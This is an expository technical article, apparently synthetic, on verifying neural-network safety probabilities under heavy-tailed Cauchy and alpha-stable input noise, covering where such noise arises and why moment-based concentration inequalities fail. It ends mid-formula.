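# Heavy-tailed input noise and neural network safety: why moment-based guarantees fail and what replaces them

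## Safety probabilities and the Cauchy distribution

Probabilistic verification of a neural network means computing or bounding the probability that the network's output is safe when its input is random. For example, the input might be noisy sensor readings, the network might be a controller that steers an aircraft away from other traffic, and a safe output might be a commanded turn within some range. Most researchers in this area assume Gaussian noise, and many of their methods start from its mean and variance. The Cauchy distribution is the standard example of noise that has neither. It is also bell-shaped and occurs in certain sensors and images, but it produces huge values so often that its mean and variance don't exist. Guarantees for such noise therefore need methods that don't rely on the mean and variance.

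### The chance constraint

Write f for the network, X for the random input and S for the set of outputs that count as safe. Pilipovsky, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Characteristic Functions*, express the safety requirement as a *chance constraint*:

P(f(X) ∈ S) ≥ 1 − p

Here p is the failure probability the designer will accept. With p = 0.05, the network passes if a random input leads to a safe output at least 95% of the time. The safe set is usually a region with flat faces, so a few linear inequalities are enough to check whether an output is in it.

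The network in their work is a feedforward ReLU network, which passes its input x₀ through a chain of layers. Layer k multiplies what it receives by a weight matrix Wₖ, adds a bias vector bₖ, and replaces every negative component of the result with zero:

xₖ₊₁ = max(0, Wₖxₖ + bₖ)

The function max(0, z) is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), and every layer except the last applies it. Each ReLU is linear on either side of a single kink at zero, so the network is piecewise linear. The input space splits into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each one f is a fixed matrix times the input plus a constant.

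Most verification tools take a bounded set of inputs, typically a box around a nominal input, and try to prove that no input in the set leads to an unsafe output. This involves no probabilities. The field's annual competition uses problems of this kind. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier for handwritten digits, one input image, and a threshold on how far the image may change. A tool gained 10 points for a right answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, which is a sensible ratio if the aim is a *sound* method, one that never certifies a false statement.

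This set-up does not suit unbounded noise, because Gaussian and Cauchy noise give every region of the input space positive probability, so the box would have to be the whole space. Far enough out in any direction, a ReLU network stays on a single linear piece, where each output is either constant or grows without bound in magnitude. If S is bounded, a worst-case verifier will therefore nearly always find a violation somewhere. That result is correct but has little practical use, since the violating input may be so improbable that it would never occur in practice.

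The obvious fix is to return to a finite box and track the probability outside it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, observe that existing range-analysis methods can hardly handle Gaussian noise because its values are unbounded. They suggest replacing the whole space with a large bounded set that contains the input with probability above, say, 99.999%. For one Gaussian input, the set must extend about 4.4 standard deviations on each side, which takes little computation to cover. For Cauchy noise, the distance needed to reach the same probability depends on the distribution's quantiles.

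### Quantiles, moments and the moment generating function

If X has *density* ψ, then P(a ≤ X ≤ b) is the integral of ψ from a to b. The *cumulative distribution function* is F(x) = P(X ≤ x). The *quantile* Q(u) is the smallest x for which F(x) ≥ u, so Q(0.5) is the median, and the interval from Q(0.025) to Q(0.975) holds the central 95% of a continuous distribution. Every distribution has a function F and a quantile for every u between 0 and 1, however heavy its tails.

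Moments are a different sort of object because they are averages. The k-th *moment* is

E[Xᵏ] = ∫ xᵏ ψ(x) dx

with the integral running over the whole line. The first moment is the mean, and the variance is E[(X − E[X])²], the mean squared distance from the mean. The *moment generating function*, or MGF, is

M(t) = E[exp(tX)]

for real t. If it is finite on some interval around t = 0, its k-th derivative at zero is the k-th moment, hence the name. For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ² it equals exp(μt + σ²t²/2), which is finite for every t.

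Moments and the moment generating function are integrals over an infinite range, so they converge only if the density decays fast enough to offset the growth of xᵏ or exp(tx). The Gaussian density falls like exp(−x²/2σ²), which is fast enough for every power and every exponential. The Cauchy density decays too slowly for the integral to converge even at k = 1.

### The Cauchy distribution

With centre x₀ and scale γ > 0, the Cauchy distribution has

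- density ψ(x) = γ / (π(γ² + (x − x₀)²))
- distribution function F(x) = 1/2 + arctan((x − x₀)/γ) / π
- quantile function Q(u) = x₀ + γ tan(π(u − 1/2))

The standard Cauchy has x₀ = 0 and γ = 1. Both parameters can be interpreted without averaging. NIST's *Cauchy Distribution*, an entry in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, lists the centre x₀ as both the median and the peak of the density. The scale γ is the distance from the median to either quartile, because tan(π/4) = 1. The quantile formula can also be used to simulate a standard Cauchy value, by picking an angle uniformly between −90° and 90° and taking its tangent. Most angles give modest values, but angles near ±90° give enormous ones and are not rare.

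To see that the mean does not exist, take the standard case and integrate the positive side up to some cutoff A:

∫₀ᴬ x / (π(1 + x²)) dx = ln(1 + A²) / (2π)

The logarithm grows without limit, so the positive half of the integral is +∞. By symmetry the negative half is −∞, and the mean would be their sum, which is undefined.

The Cauchy distribution has no defined mean, even though its curve is symmetric about zero. The two halves of the integral for the mean cancel if the cutoffs are −A and A, but integrating from −A to 2A and letting A grow gives ln(2)/π, about 0.22. Other ratios between the cutoffs give other limits, and there is no mathematical reason to choose one over another.

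The second moment is infinite, because the integral of x²/(π(1 + x²)) from −A to A is (2/π)(A − arctan A), which grows in proportion to A. The mean squared distance from any fixed point is also infinite. The variance is strictly undefined, since its definition requires a mean, but authors commonly and harmlessly call it infinite. The MGF M(t) is infinite for every t except zero, because exp(tx) outgrows every power of x in one of the two tails.

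On a plot the standard Cauchy and the standard Gaussian look like cousins. Their tails are another matter.

| | Standard Gaussian | Standard Cauchy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a value beyond ±3 | 0.27% | 20.5% |
| Probability of a value beyond ±10 | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ | 6.3% |
| Probability of a value beyond ±100 | about 10⁻²¹⁷⁴ | 0.64% |
| Central 95% interval | ±1.96 | ±12.7 |

The last row matches StatsRef's *Cauchy distribution*, an online reference entry, which gives 97.5% points of 12.7 for the Cauchy and 1.96 for the Gaussian. The table slightly exaggerates the difference between the distributions, because one unit of γ is not equivalent to one standard deviation. A Gaussian with the same quartiles as the Cauchy has a standard deviation of about 1.48. Using this value raises the Gaussian's first entry to about 4% and its second to roughly 10⁻¹¹, so the mismatch in scale explains very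 little of the difference.

When c is large compared with γ, the probability of landing more than c from the centre is close to 2γ/(πc), so a tenfold increase in c reduces the probability only by a factor of ten. An interval that holds 99.999% of a standard Cauchy must therefore extend to about ±63,700, compared with ±4.4 for a standard Gaussian. *Extreme proxies for causal identification* (2026), a statistics paper that exploits outliers, treats the Gaussian as "essentially bounded" because even a million observations are unlikely to include one more than five standard deviations above the mean. A million standard Cauchy draws would include about 63,000 values above 5.

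### What "heavy-tailed" means

Such distributions are called "heavy-tailed", but different fields define the term differently. In *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, Nair, Wierman and Zwart use the broadest definition in common use, in which a distribution is heavy-tailed if its right tail decays more slowly than every exponential curve exp(−μx) with μ > 0. They prove that this is equivalent to M(t) being infinite for every t > 0, and note that Chernoff bounds, a family of tail bounds that use the MGF, therefore do not apply.

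This definition includes a lot of noise with fairly mild tails. A log-normal variable, whose logarithm is Gaussian, has finite moments of every order, but its MGF is infinite for every positive argument. Methods that need an MGF therefore fail on log-normal noise, even though methods that need only a variance still work.

A narrower usage applies "heavy-tailed" only to distributions with infinite variance. The usual measure of tail heaviness is the tail index α, where the probability of exceeding x falls roughly like x^(−α). As *Extreme proxies for causal identification* notes, an index below 2 makes the variance infinite. A still narrower class has no finite mean and includes the Cauchy distribution, which has α = 1.

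The differences matter when a paper claims results for heavy-tailed noise. *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (2026), which concerns noise in the gradient estimates used to train a network, calls noise heavy-tailed when it has a finite p-th moment for some p between 1 and 2 but not necessarily a finite variance. A finite p-th moment with p above 1 guarantees a mean, which the Cauchy distribution lacks, so a theorem that relies on this definition does not cover Cauchy noise.

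Two families of distributions cover these grades. The tail index of Student's t equals its degrees of freedom, ν. The distribution is Cauchy at ν = 1 and approaches the Gaussian as ν grows. Its absolute moments E|X|ᵏ are finite only for k < ν, so lowering ν from 5 to 1 eliminates the higher moments first, then the variance at ν = 2, and finally the mean at ν = 1. The MGF does not exist for any ν in this range.

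For an *alpha-stable* distribution, the sum of two independent copies has the same form as each copy, up to a shift and a change of scale. The index α runs from just above 0 up to 2. The Gaussian is the case α = 2, and the Cauchy is the symmetric case α = 1. When α is below 2, E|X|ᵏ is finite for positive k below α and infinite for k at or above α (Nolan, 2017, *Stable Distributions*). Every member of the family except the Gaussian therefore has infinite variance, even at α = 1.9, where the density looks much like a Gaussian one.

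| Distribution | MGF finite around zero | Finite variance | Finite mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (α = 2) | yes | yes | yes |
| Log-normal | no | yes | yes |
| Student's t, ν above 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Student's t, ν above 1 and up to 2 | no | no | yes |
| Alpha-stable, α between 1 and 2 | no | no | yes |
| Cauchy (ν = 1, α = 1) | no | no | no |
| Alpha-stable, α below 1 | no | no | no |

From here on, "heavy-tailed" means noise without a finite variance, which covers the last four rows. The Cauchy distribution is the main test case because it also has no mean, yet its formulas are short.

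### The safety probability always exists

The chance constraint concerns the safety probability P(f(X) ∈ S), which exists under Cauchy noise just as it does under Gaussian noise. To see why, define a variable B that equals 1 when f(X) lies in S and 0 when it does not. Because B takes only these two values, it always has a mean, equal to P(f(X) ∈ S), and its variance is at most 1/4, whatever the distribution of X. Cauchy noise instead breaks the method that first summarises X or f(X) by its moments and then uses those moments to bound the probability.

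A single-neuron network shows the difference. Let f(x) = max(0, x), let X be standard Cauchy, and call an output safe if it is at most 10. The output is safe exactly when X ≤ 10, so the safety probability is F(10) = 1/2 + arctan(10)/π, or about 96.8%. The network meets the chance constraint with p = 0.05 and fails it with p = 0.01. Yet the mean output is infinite because its integral diverges logarithmically, as before, so a bound that depends on the mean output is uninformative. Mistaking the noise for a standard Gaussian would be worse than having no bound, because it would give a failure probability of about 10⁻²³ when the true figure is 3.2%.

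For one neuron, we can read the safety probability off F, but many neurons and several inputs require another method, and the choice starts to matter. Pilipovsky and colleagues tested random networks with ten hidden neurons and two Cauchy inputs, centred at 1 and −1 with scale 1, and required a non-negative output with probability at least 95%. For one of these networks, brute-force sampling put the safety probability at 27.9%, which is well defined but far below the requirement. They point out that three earlier verification methods would not work on this example because the input has no moments and no MGF. Their own method uses the characteristic function, E[exp(itX)], which exists for every distribution.

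## Where Cauchy-like noise comes from in sensors and images

Pilipovsky and colleagues justify their Cauchy inputs by stating that such noise arises in sensing and imaging, citing two papers on image restoration. There are good physical reasons to expect it, since dividing by a quantity that can come close to zero produces a Cauchy-like tail, and sensors do this in several ways. Models with infinite variance also fit field data, notably radar images of cities and sound recordings from warm shallow seas. However, most of the fitted tails are lighter than a Cauchy tail, and image restoration researchers usually add the Cauchy noise themselves.

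### Four mechanisms

Suppose D is a random quantity whose density ψ is continuous and positive at zero. Its reciprocal exceeds c in magnitude exactly when D lies within 1/c of zero, so for large c

P(|1/D| > c) ≈ 2ψ(0)/c

The tail shrinks in proportion to 1/c, as a Cauchy tail does, so 1/D has no finite mean. This can happen even when D is Gaussian or bounded, because the probability in the far tail depends only on ψ(0).

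If X and Y are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero, their ratio X/Y has exactly a Cauchy distribution. When both have standard deviation 1, the point (Y, X) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The line from the origin to that point has slope X/Y, so X/Y is the tangent of a uniformly random angle, which matches the earlier recipe for a standard Cauchy value. If X and Y have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the Cauchy distribution has scale σ₁/σ₂.

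Such quotients appear when a system normalises a reading by a noisy reference, and in ratio images, where software divides one colour band by another, pixel by pixel, to cancel differences in lighting. In a very dark pixel, both bands are almost entirely noise after the software subtracts the background level, so their ratio is close to Cauchy. In a bright pixel, the denominator is almost always far from zero. If its mean is five standard deviations above zero, its density at zero is about 4 × 10⁻⁶ of what it would be with mean zero, and for a given numerator the tail of the ratio shrinks in proportion. The ratio still has no mean, but its extreme values are so rare that they would seldom be noticed.

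Converting angles to positions can also produce Cauchy noise. A sensor at distance h from a long straight wall reports the direction θ of an object on the wall, measured from the perpendicular, so the object's position along the wall is h tan θ. If θ is uniform between −90° and 90°, tan θ is standard Cauchy and the position is Cauchy with centre 0 and scale h. A working sensor's errors cluster around the true bearing, but any error distribution with some density at 90° still produces the same kind of tail, because tan θ is sin θ / cos θ and the cosine vanishes there. Bearing-based localisation is therefore most prone to very large errors when the line of sight is nearly parallel to the wall or, with two sensors, when their lines of sight are nearly parallel to each other.

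A stereo camera estimates depth from two images. An object appears at slightly different places in the images from two cameras with focal length F, in pixels, and separation B. The shift is the *disparity* D, and the depth is Z = FB/D. If the matching error is Gaussian, the measured D has positive density at zero, so the computed Z has no mean.

How much this matters depends on distance. With a focal length of 700 pixels, a camera separation of 12 cm and a disparity error with a standard deviation of half a pixel, an object 10 m away has a true disparity of 8.4 pixels. That is almost 17 standard deviations from zero, and the probability of computing a depth beyond 1 km is around 10⁻⁶². For an object 100 m away, the disparity is 0.84 pixels and the same probability is 1.9%. The mean does not exist in either case, but a safety engineer would need to care only about the second.

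The fourth mechanism adds up many sources. Scatter emitters independently over a d-dimensional space with the same average density everywhere, an arrangement known as a Poisson field. Let an emitter at distance r contribute +r^(−a) or −r^(−a) to the reading, with equal probability. Now lay a second, independent field of the same density over the first:

- The new reading is the sum of two independent copies of the old one.
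- The combined field is also a single field with twice the density. That is the original field with every distance multiplied by 2^(−1/d), which multiplies every contribution by 2^(a/d).

The sum of two copies therefore has the same distribution as one copy scaled up by 2^(a/d). For a symmetric alpha-stable distribution this factor is 2^(1/α), so the reading is alpha-stable with

α = d/a

On a plane with a = 2, α = 1 and the reading is Cauchy. In three dimensions, the same a gives α = 1.5. The argument requires a > d/2, because otherwise the remote emitters' contributions do not add up to a finite total.

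Very large readings come almost entirely from the nearest emitter, when its distance is close to zero. Real emitters are never at distance zero, and a minimum distance r₀ caps each contribution at r₀^(−a). Every moment then exists, although the noise may still look alpha-stable over the observed range.

### Radar images

Synthetic aperture radar, or SAR, builds an image of the ground from echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects along its path. Each pixel is a complex number that sums the reflections from many objects. If these reflections are all small, the real and imaginary parts are Gaussian by the central limit theorem. But a city has many objects, such as steel roofs and cars, that can reflect far more than everything around them.

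In *Fast Cauchy-Rician Modelling of SAR Images with Method of Algebraic Moments Estimator*, Li and Kuruoğlu (2023) replaced the Gaussian with a two-dimensional Cauchy distribution and tested the resulting model of pixel brightness on ten scenes from the Sentinel-1 satellite. They compared it with four older models by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero for a perfect fit. The Cauchy model had the lowest divergence on all six cities, a desert and a mountain, and the highest on forest and sea. Its margin over the next-best model was large on the mountain (0.100 against 0.237) but small on the desert (0.178 against 0.182). It also overestimated the peak in a city scene, though it fitted the tail well, and Li and Kuruoğlu conclude that it is "a bit too impulsive".

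In *Complex Isotropic α-Stable-Rician Model for Heterogeneous SAR Images* (2023), the same two researchers then estimated α from the data, along with the centre and scale, for 21 Sentinel-1 scenes. In the twelve heterogeneous scenes, mainly cities and sea with ships, α was generally between 1.3 and 1.9, and the α-stable-Rician model had the lowest divergence in ten of them. A generalised Gaussian model, whose moments are all finite, fit best in the other two and in all nine scenes of desert, vegetation and mountain. The earlier comparison had not included that model, so the Cauchy model's wins on desert and mountain are weaker evidence in its favour.

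Even the best of the five models may fit only roughly. For the alpha-stable model, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov score, which is the largest gap between the fitted and observed distribution functions, ranged from 0.05 to 0.10 across the nine cities. This gap is at least as large as the total failure probability allowed by a chance constraint with p = 0.05. Li and Kuruoglu's plots suggest that the misfit tends to lie between the peak and the tail, so the model may fit the tail better than the score implies.

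The fitting methods are a small preview of how to work without moments. Matching a mean and variance is impossible here, so Li and Kuruoğlu match averages of bounded functions, which always exist. For the Cauchy model, with x as the pixel's brightness, one of these is

E[1/√(x² + b²)] = 1/√((γ + b)² + δ²)

where b is any positive constant, γ is the scale and δ is the distance of the distribution's centre from zero. A second average of the same type supplies the other equation, and the two together give γ and δ directly. On a patch of 200 by 200 pixels this took 68 milliseconds, compared with more than an hour for an earlier simulation-based method.

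It is also hard to use these results to justify heavy-tailed *noise*, because the fits describe how brightness varies across a scene. The brightest pixels come from real roofs and ships, so they include the signal that a ship-detection network is meant to detect.

### Underwater sound and radio

Snapping shrimp provide clearer evidence. Their short, loud snaps dominate the high-frequency sound of warm shallow waters, and most published fits put α between 1.5 and 1.98. The emitter formula gives α = 2, just above that range, for shrimp on a seabed (d = 2) whose sound pressure falls as 1/r (a = 1). Cracking and colliding ice also produces impulsive noise, and an alpha-stable distribution fits Arctic recordings of it better than a Gaussian does.

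Most underwater noise has lighter tails. *Underwater Acoustic Channel Library* (Li, Chitre and colleagues, 2026) collects sound-transmission data from eight sites so that engineers can test underwater modems under realistic conditions. It uses a Gaussian noise model for six sites, in the North Atlantic, off Norway, Hawaii and Japan, and at the Mariana Trench. Only Singapore needed an alpha-stable model. The eighth site has no fitted noise model because it had no recordings without a signal.

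For Singapore, they estimated α from quantiles. They then generated artificial noise, and its quantiles agreed well with those of the recording. This is good evidence about the values that occur often enough to record. Quantile estimators of α typically compare a wide quantile range with a narrow one. For example, the distance from the 5% to the 95% quantile is 2.4 times the interquartile range for a Gaussian and 6.3 times for a Cauchy distribution. But an estimate based on the central 90% of the data describes the far tail only by extrapolation, and a recording of any length is consistent with a distribution that is cut off somewhere beyond the largest recorded value.

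Shrimp snaps also come in bursts. Mahmood and Chitre report in *Modeling Colored Impulsive Noise by Markov Chains and Alpha-Stable Processes* that the usual models, which draw each sample independently, reproduce the amplitudes of shrimp noise but not this clustering. A network often takes many successive samples as one input, so a safety probability that assumes independent samples can be wrong even when the tail index α is right.

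Engineers do feed such noise to neural networks. *Dolphin broadband transient vocalization detection in impulsive ambient noise* (Vishnu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a convolutional network trained to find dolphin clicks and pulses in recordings from ten island sites around Singapore. Its input is half a second of raw sound, or 22,050 numbers. The team's earlier detector, which looked for whistles, first suppressed shrimp snaps with a nonlinear filter. For the new detector, they left out all such steps, including clipping, because these would flatten the sharp peaks that distinguish a dolphin's click from a shrimp's snap. The network therefore receives the impulses at full height, up to the limit of the recorders' range.

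In radio, the emitter argument links the tail index to how quickly signals fade. Engineers usually describe fading by received power, which is the square of the amplitude. If power falls as r^(−η), then a = η/2, and α = 4/η for transmitters scattered over a plane. An exponent of 4, the standard figure for a direct signal that interferes with its own reflection from the ground, gives Cauchy interference. An exponent of 3 gives α = 1.33. In free space the exponent is 2, which gives α = 2, the Gaussian boundary, where the sum over an infinite plane stops converging. *Generalized Interference Models in Doubly Stochastic Poisson Random Fields for Wideband Communications* (2012) extends such models to fields whose density is itself random. It cites work by other engineers on a receiver designed specifically for Cauchy interference in a short-range radio network.

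### The Cauchy model in image restoration

Image restoration is where the Cauchy distribution appears most explicitly by name. Let u be the clean image and f the noisy one (in this subsection f no longer stands for a network). If each pixel of f equals the pixel of u plus independent Cauchy noise with scale γ, the probability density of observing f is a product of factors γ / (π(γ² + (u − f)²)). The most probable clean image maximises that product times a prior, which expresses what images usually look like. Taking the negative logarithm turns this into a minimisation:

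minimise TV(u) + (λ/2) Σ log(γ² + (u − f)²)

The sum runs over the pixels. TV(u) is the *total variation*, the summed size of brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, which penalises speckle but allows sharp edges. The weight λ balances the two terms. For Gaussian noise, the same derivation replaces the sum of logarithms with a sum of squared errors, Σ (u − f)².

The logarithmic term gives outliers less weight because its slope eventually falls. If r is the difference u − f at one pixel, squared error pulls u towards the observed value with a force of 2r, which grows without limit. The logarithmic term pulls with a force of 2r/(γ² + r²), which peaks at r = γ and then falls towards zero. With γ = 5, a pixel that is off by 200 grey levels pulls about one-twentieth as hard as a pixel that is off by 5. Under squared error it would pull 40 times as hard, and a single corrupted pixel could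 leave a visible smear.

However, the logarithmic term is convex only for |r| < γ, so the problem can have several local minima. *Variational Approach for Restoring Blurred Images with Cauchy Noise* (Sciacchitano, Dong and Zeng, 2015) addresses this by adding a penalty w(u − ũ)² at each pixel, where ũ is the output of a median filter, which replaces each pixel by the median of its neighbourhood. The logarithmic term's second derivative is at least −1/(4γ²), and the penalty adds 2w, so the whole problem is convex if 8wγ² ≥ 1.

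In *Cauchy Noise Removal by Nonconvex ADMM with Convergence Guarantees*, Mei, Dong and colleagues (2017) removed the penalty because it pulls the answer towards the median filter's result, which is often poor. They split the problem into two easier ones, solved them alternately, and proved that the iteration converges to a stationary point. On the standard "Cameraman" test image with γ = 5, their restoration had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 28.7 decibels (higher is better), compared with 26.5 for the convex method, 25.9 for the median filter and 19.0 for the noisy image.

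Because the problem is not convex, the result depended on the starting point. Starting from the median-filtered image gave 26.3 decibels, and starting from the raw noisy image gave 23.8. The best start was the noisy image clipped to the range from 0 to 255. An 8-bit image cannot hold values outside this range, so clipping has an effect only because the noise is artificial. At γ = 5, about 1.2% of Cauchy draws exceed 255 in magnitude, so roughly 800 of the image's 65,536 pixels received noise larger than the full range from black to white.

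Mei and colleagues generated this noise by multiplying γ by the ratio of two Gaussian random numbers, then added it to ten test images. They say Cauchy noise usually arises in radar echoes, low-frequency atmospheric noise and underwater acoustic signals, but their experiments use none of these. Pilipovsky and colleagues cite two papers for Cauchy noise in sensing and imaging, this one and the 2015 paper.

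Newer work has mostly refined the algorithms. Jung (2022) models a mixture of Cauchy and Gaussian noise, which is more plausible for a camera with both ordinary electronic noise and occasional spikes. Wei, Li and Weng (2023), in *Cauchy Noise Removal via Convergent Plug-and-Play Framework with Outliers Detection*, add a map that marks outlying pixels, and Chen and Wang (2024) replace total variation with a nonconvex penalty. Some optimisation researchers now use the model as a convenient hard test problem. *A VMiPG method for composite optimization with nonsmooth term* (2023) compares two solvers on images with simulated blur and Cauchy noise, and *An Improved Boosted DC Algorithm for Nonsmooth Functions* (2026) applies its own solver to the same logarithmic term.

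### Measured or assumed

| Data | Basis for α | α |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Kuruoglu: radar scenes of cities and ships | Estimated | About 1.3 to 1.9 |
| Li and Kuruoğlu: radar scenes, Cauchy model | Fixed in advance | 1 |
| Snapping-shrimp noise | Estimated | Mostly 1.5 to 1.98 |
| Li and colleagues: six other underwater sites | Gaussian model | 2 |
| Mei and colleagues: restoration tests | Simulated noise | 1 |

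Researchers' estimates of α were above 1, and the value 1 appears only where they chose it. The evidence for infinite variance is therefore much stronger than the evidence for an undefined mean, and a method that needs only a finite mean might still work on shrimp noise or city radar. The strongest case for a tail index of exactly 1 is geometric, as in stereo depth, but the tail there may contain almost no probability.

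Assuming Cauchy noise as a worst case is cautious about extreme inputs, but it can underestimate the probability of moderate ones. In the tail, a tenfold larger threshold cuts the probability by a factor of ten for Cauchy noise (α = 1) and by about 32 when α = 1.5. But a standard Cauchy variable lands between 1 and 3 units from its centre about 30% of the time, compared with about 46% for a Gaussian with the same quartiles. If a network fails on moderate disturbances but copes with huge ones, perhaps because its output saturates, assuming Cauchy noise would make it look safer than it is.

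## Why averages and concentration inequalities fail

A *concentration inequality* bounds the probability that a random quantity is far from its mean or median. Engineers use these inequalities to bound the failure probability from a few facts about the noise. They also explain why the average of many readings is normally a better estimate than a single reading. The standard inequalities all depend on an expected value that is infinite or undefined for Cauchy noise. For noise with α between 1 and 2, where most field measurements lie, the mean exists and some of the methods still work, but they need far more data.

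### Five inequalities and where their proofs break

*Markov's inequality* applies to any non-negative random variable Y and any c > 0:

P(Y ≥ c) ≤ E[Y]/c

To prove Markov's inequality, let B equal 1 when Y ≥ c and 0 otherwise. Then Y is always at least cB, so E[Y] is at least c·P(Y ≥ c), and dividing by c gives P(Y ≥ c) ≤ E[Y]/c. The argument holds even if E[Y] is infinite, but the bound is then infinite too. This happens when Y = |X| and X is Cauchy noise, although the true probability is only about 2/(πc).

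*Chebyshev's inequality* is Markov's inequality applied to (X − μ)², where μ is the mean and σ² the variance:

P(|X − μ| ≥ c) ≤ σ²/c²

Chebyshev's inequality requires a mean μ and a variance σ², and Cauchy noise has neither. Estimating σ² from data is dangerous because a sample variance is always finite, which hides the problem. For n standard Cauchy readings, the sample variance is typically about 1.4n, so 1,000 readings give roughly 1,400. With that estimate, the inequality would put the probability of a value beyond ±10,000 at no more than 0.0014%, but the true probability is 0.0064%.

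*Chernoff bounds* apply Markov's inequality to exp(tX), which gives

P(X ≥ c) ≤ exp(−tc) M(t)

for every t ≥ 0, and the user picks the best t. For a standard Gaussian that is t = c, and the bound is exp(−c²/2). For Cauchy noise M(t) is infinite at every positive t, and t = 0 gives only P ≤ 1. The method is most powerful for sums, because the MGF of a sum of independent variables is the product of their MGFs, so the bound shrinks exponentially with the number of terms.

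A variable X with mean μ is *sub-Gaussian* if the moment generating function of X − μ is at most exp(s²t²/2) for some s and all t. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) point out in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* that this condition is strict. It amounts to requiring that the p-th root of E|X − μ|ᵖ grow no faster than √p, so every moment must exist.

*Bernstein's inequality* replaces the MGF condition with one on the moments themselves. It assumes that E|X − μ|ᵏ ≤ (k!/2)σ²bᵏ⁻² for some b and every k ≥ 2. The proof expands exp(t(X − μ)) as a power series, bounds each term with this assumption, and finishes with a Chernoff bound. For the average X̄ of n independent values, the result is

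P(|X̄ − μ| ≥ c) ≤ 2 exp(−nc² / (2(σ² + bc)))

With Cauchy noise, the series already fails at k = 2.

*Hoeffding's inequality* assumes that every value lies between two limits a and b:

P(|X̄ − μ| ≥ c) ≤ 2 exp(−2nc²/(b − a)²)

The proof of Hoeffding's inequality uses the fact that the exponential curve between a and b lies below the straight line joining its endpoints. Without finite endpoints there is no such line, and the probability bound tends to 2 as b − a grows. Suppose an engineer discards all readings beyond ±63,700, which keeps 99.999% of a standard Cauchy distribution. Hoeffding's inequality then applies, but it requires about 30 billion readings to guarantee that the average is within 1 of its expected value with 95% confidence. The inequality is far more useful for safe/unsafe outcomes, which take only two values whatever the noise.

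The table compares the bounds on the probability that a single value falls beyond ±3.

| Inequality | Assumption | Standard Gaussian | Standard Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov | Finite mean | 26.6% | Infinite |
| Chebyshev | Finite variance | 11.1% | Infinite |
| Chernoff | Finite MGF | 2.2% | No useful bound |
| Bernstein | Controlled moments of every order | 35% | No useful bound |
| Hoeffding | Bounded range | No useful bound | No useful bound |
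| True probability | | 0.27% | 20.5% |

Bernstein's figure is poor because the inequality is designed for averages of many values.

Markov's inequality does have a version that works for Cauchy noise. For 0 < s < 1, the fractional moment E|X|ˢ of a standard Cauchy variable is finite and equals 1/cos(πs/2), so

P(|X| ≥ c) ≤ 1 / (cˢ cos(πs/2))

At c = 100, the best choice is s ≈ 0.79, which gives a bound of 8.1%, compared with a true probability of 0.64%. The bound is valid but loose, exceeding the true probability by a factor of about e·ln c for large c.

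### The average of Cauchy values

Averaging does not reduce Cauchy noise. The characteristic function of a standard Cauchy variable is exp(−|t|). For the average of n independent copies, it is the product of n factors exp(−|t|/n), which is also exp(−|t|). Since the characteristic function determines the distribution, the average is also standard Cauchy. The probability that it lies beyond ±10 is 6.3%, whether it is taken over one reading or a million.

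Averaging does not reduce Cauchy noise because the largest reading grows in proportion to the sample size. Among n standard Cauchy values, the largest in magnitude is typically about 0.92n, so that one reading shifts the average by about 0.92, however large n is. By comparison, the largest of a million standard Gaussian values is about 5, which shifts the average by about five millionths.

The *law of large numbers* states that the average converges to the mean, provided the mean is finite. If the variance σ² is finite too, the proof is short. The average of n values has variance σ²/n, so by Chebyshev's inequality the probability that it is far from the mean goes to zero. A longer proof requires only a finite mean. It cuts off values whose magnitude exceeds a level that grows with n, and shows that for large n the cutoff rarely changes any of them. For n standard Cauchy values, though, the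 probability that a cutoff at magnitude n changes at least one of them approaches 47% as n grows.

By the *central limit theorem*, √n(X̄ − μ) approaches a Gaussian with variance σ² if σ² is finite. Standard Cauchy values don't have a finite variance, and for them √n X̄ is Cauchy with scale √n, so it spreads out as n grows.

For alpha-stable noise, the average of n readings has n^(1/α − 1) times the scale of a single reading. Making the average ten times more precise takes 100 times as many readings for Gaussian noise, 1,000 times as many at α = 1.5, and about 21,500 times as many at α = 1.3, near the bottom of the range measured for city radar. For α below 1, averaging increases the spread. At α = 0.5, the average of 100 readings is 100 times as spread out as a single reading.

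Real instruments have a maximum reading, so their noise has a finite variance and the central limit theorem holds. But the theorem may become relevant only after a very large number of readings. If an instrument discards standard Cauchy values beyond ±A, the remaining values have a variance of about 2A/π, and the average of n of them has a standard deviation of about √(2A/(πn)), which is still 0.8 at n = A. Averaging therefore starts to help only when the number of readings exceeds A, the cutoff in units of γ.

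Summarising a network by its average output has the same problem. For the single-neuron network max(0, X), the sample mean of the output does not converge, and it drifts upwards by about 0.73 with each tenfold increase in the number of samples.

### Small slope, stable output

A function f is *L-Lipschitz* if |f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L‖a − b‖ for all inputs a and b, where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. This means the slope of f is never steeper than L. Every ReLU network is L-Lipschitz for some L, and multiplying together the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector gives one such L. Researchers often train networks to have a small L in the hope that their outputs will be stable.

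For Gaussian noise there is a strong theorem behind this hope. If N is a vector of independent standard Gaussian inputs, then

P(|f(N) − E f(N)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2L²))

which *Concentration Inequalities for Statistical Inference* (2020) includes among its standard tools. The number of inputs does not appear in the formula. Consider an image of 10,000 pixels, each with standard Gaussian noise, and a network with L = 1. The noise vector has length about 100, so the slope alone would allow the output to move by about 100. The theorem guarantees that the output stays within 4 of its mean with probability above 99.9%. Individual pixel errors mostly cancel, and no single one is large enough to matter.

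With Cauchy noise, a single pixel can be large enough to change a network's output substantially. For example, a ReLU network can compute the largest of its inputs, a function with Lipschitz constant L = 1. Half the time, its output is between 3.6 and 4.0 for 10,000 standard Gaussian inputs, and between roughly 2,300 and 11,100 for 10,000 standard Cauchy inputs.

One way to see where the proof fails is through the *Poincaré inequality*, which bounds the variance of a function by its average squared slope. For standard Gaussian inputs,

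Var(f(N)) ≤ E‖∇f(N)‖²

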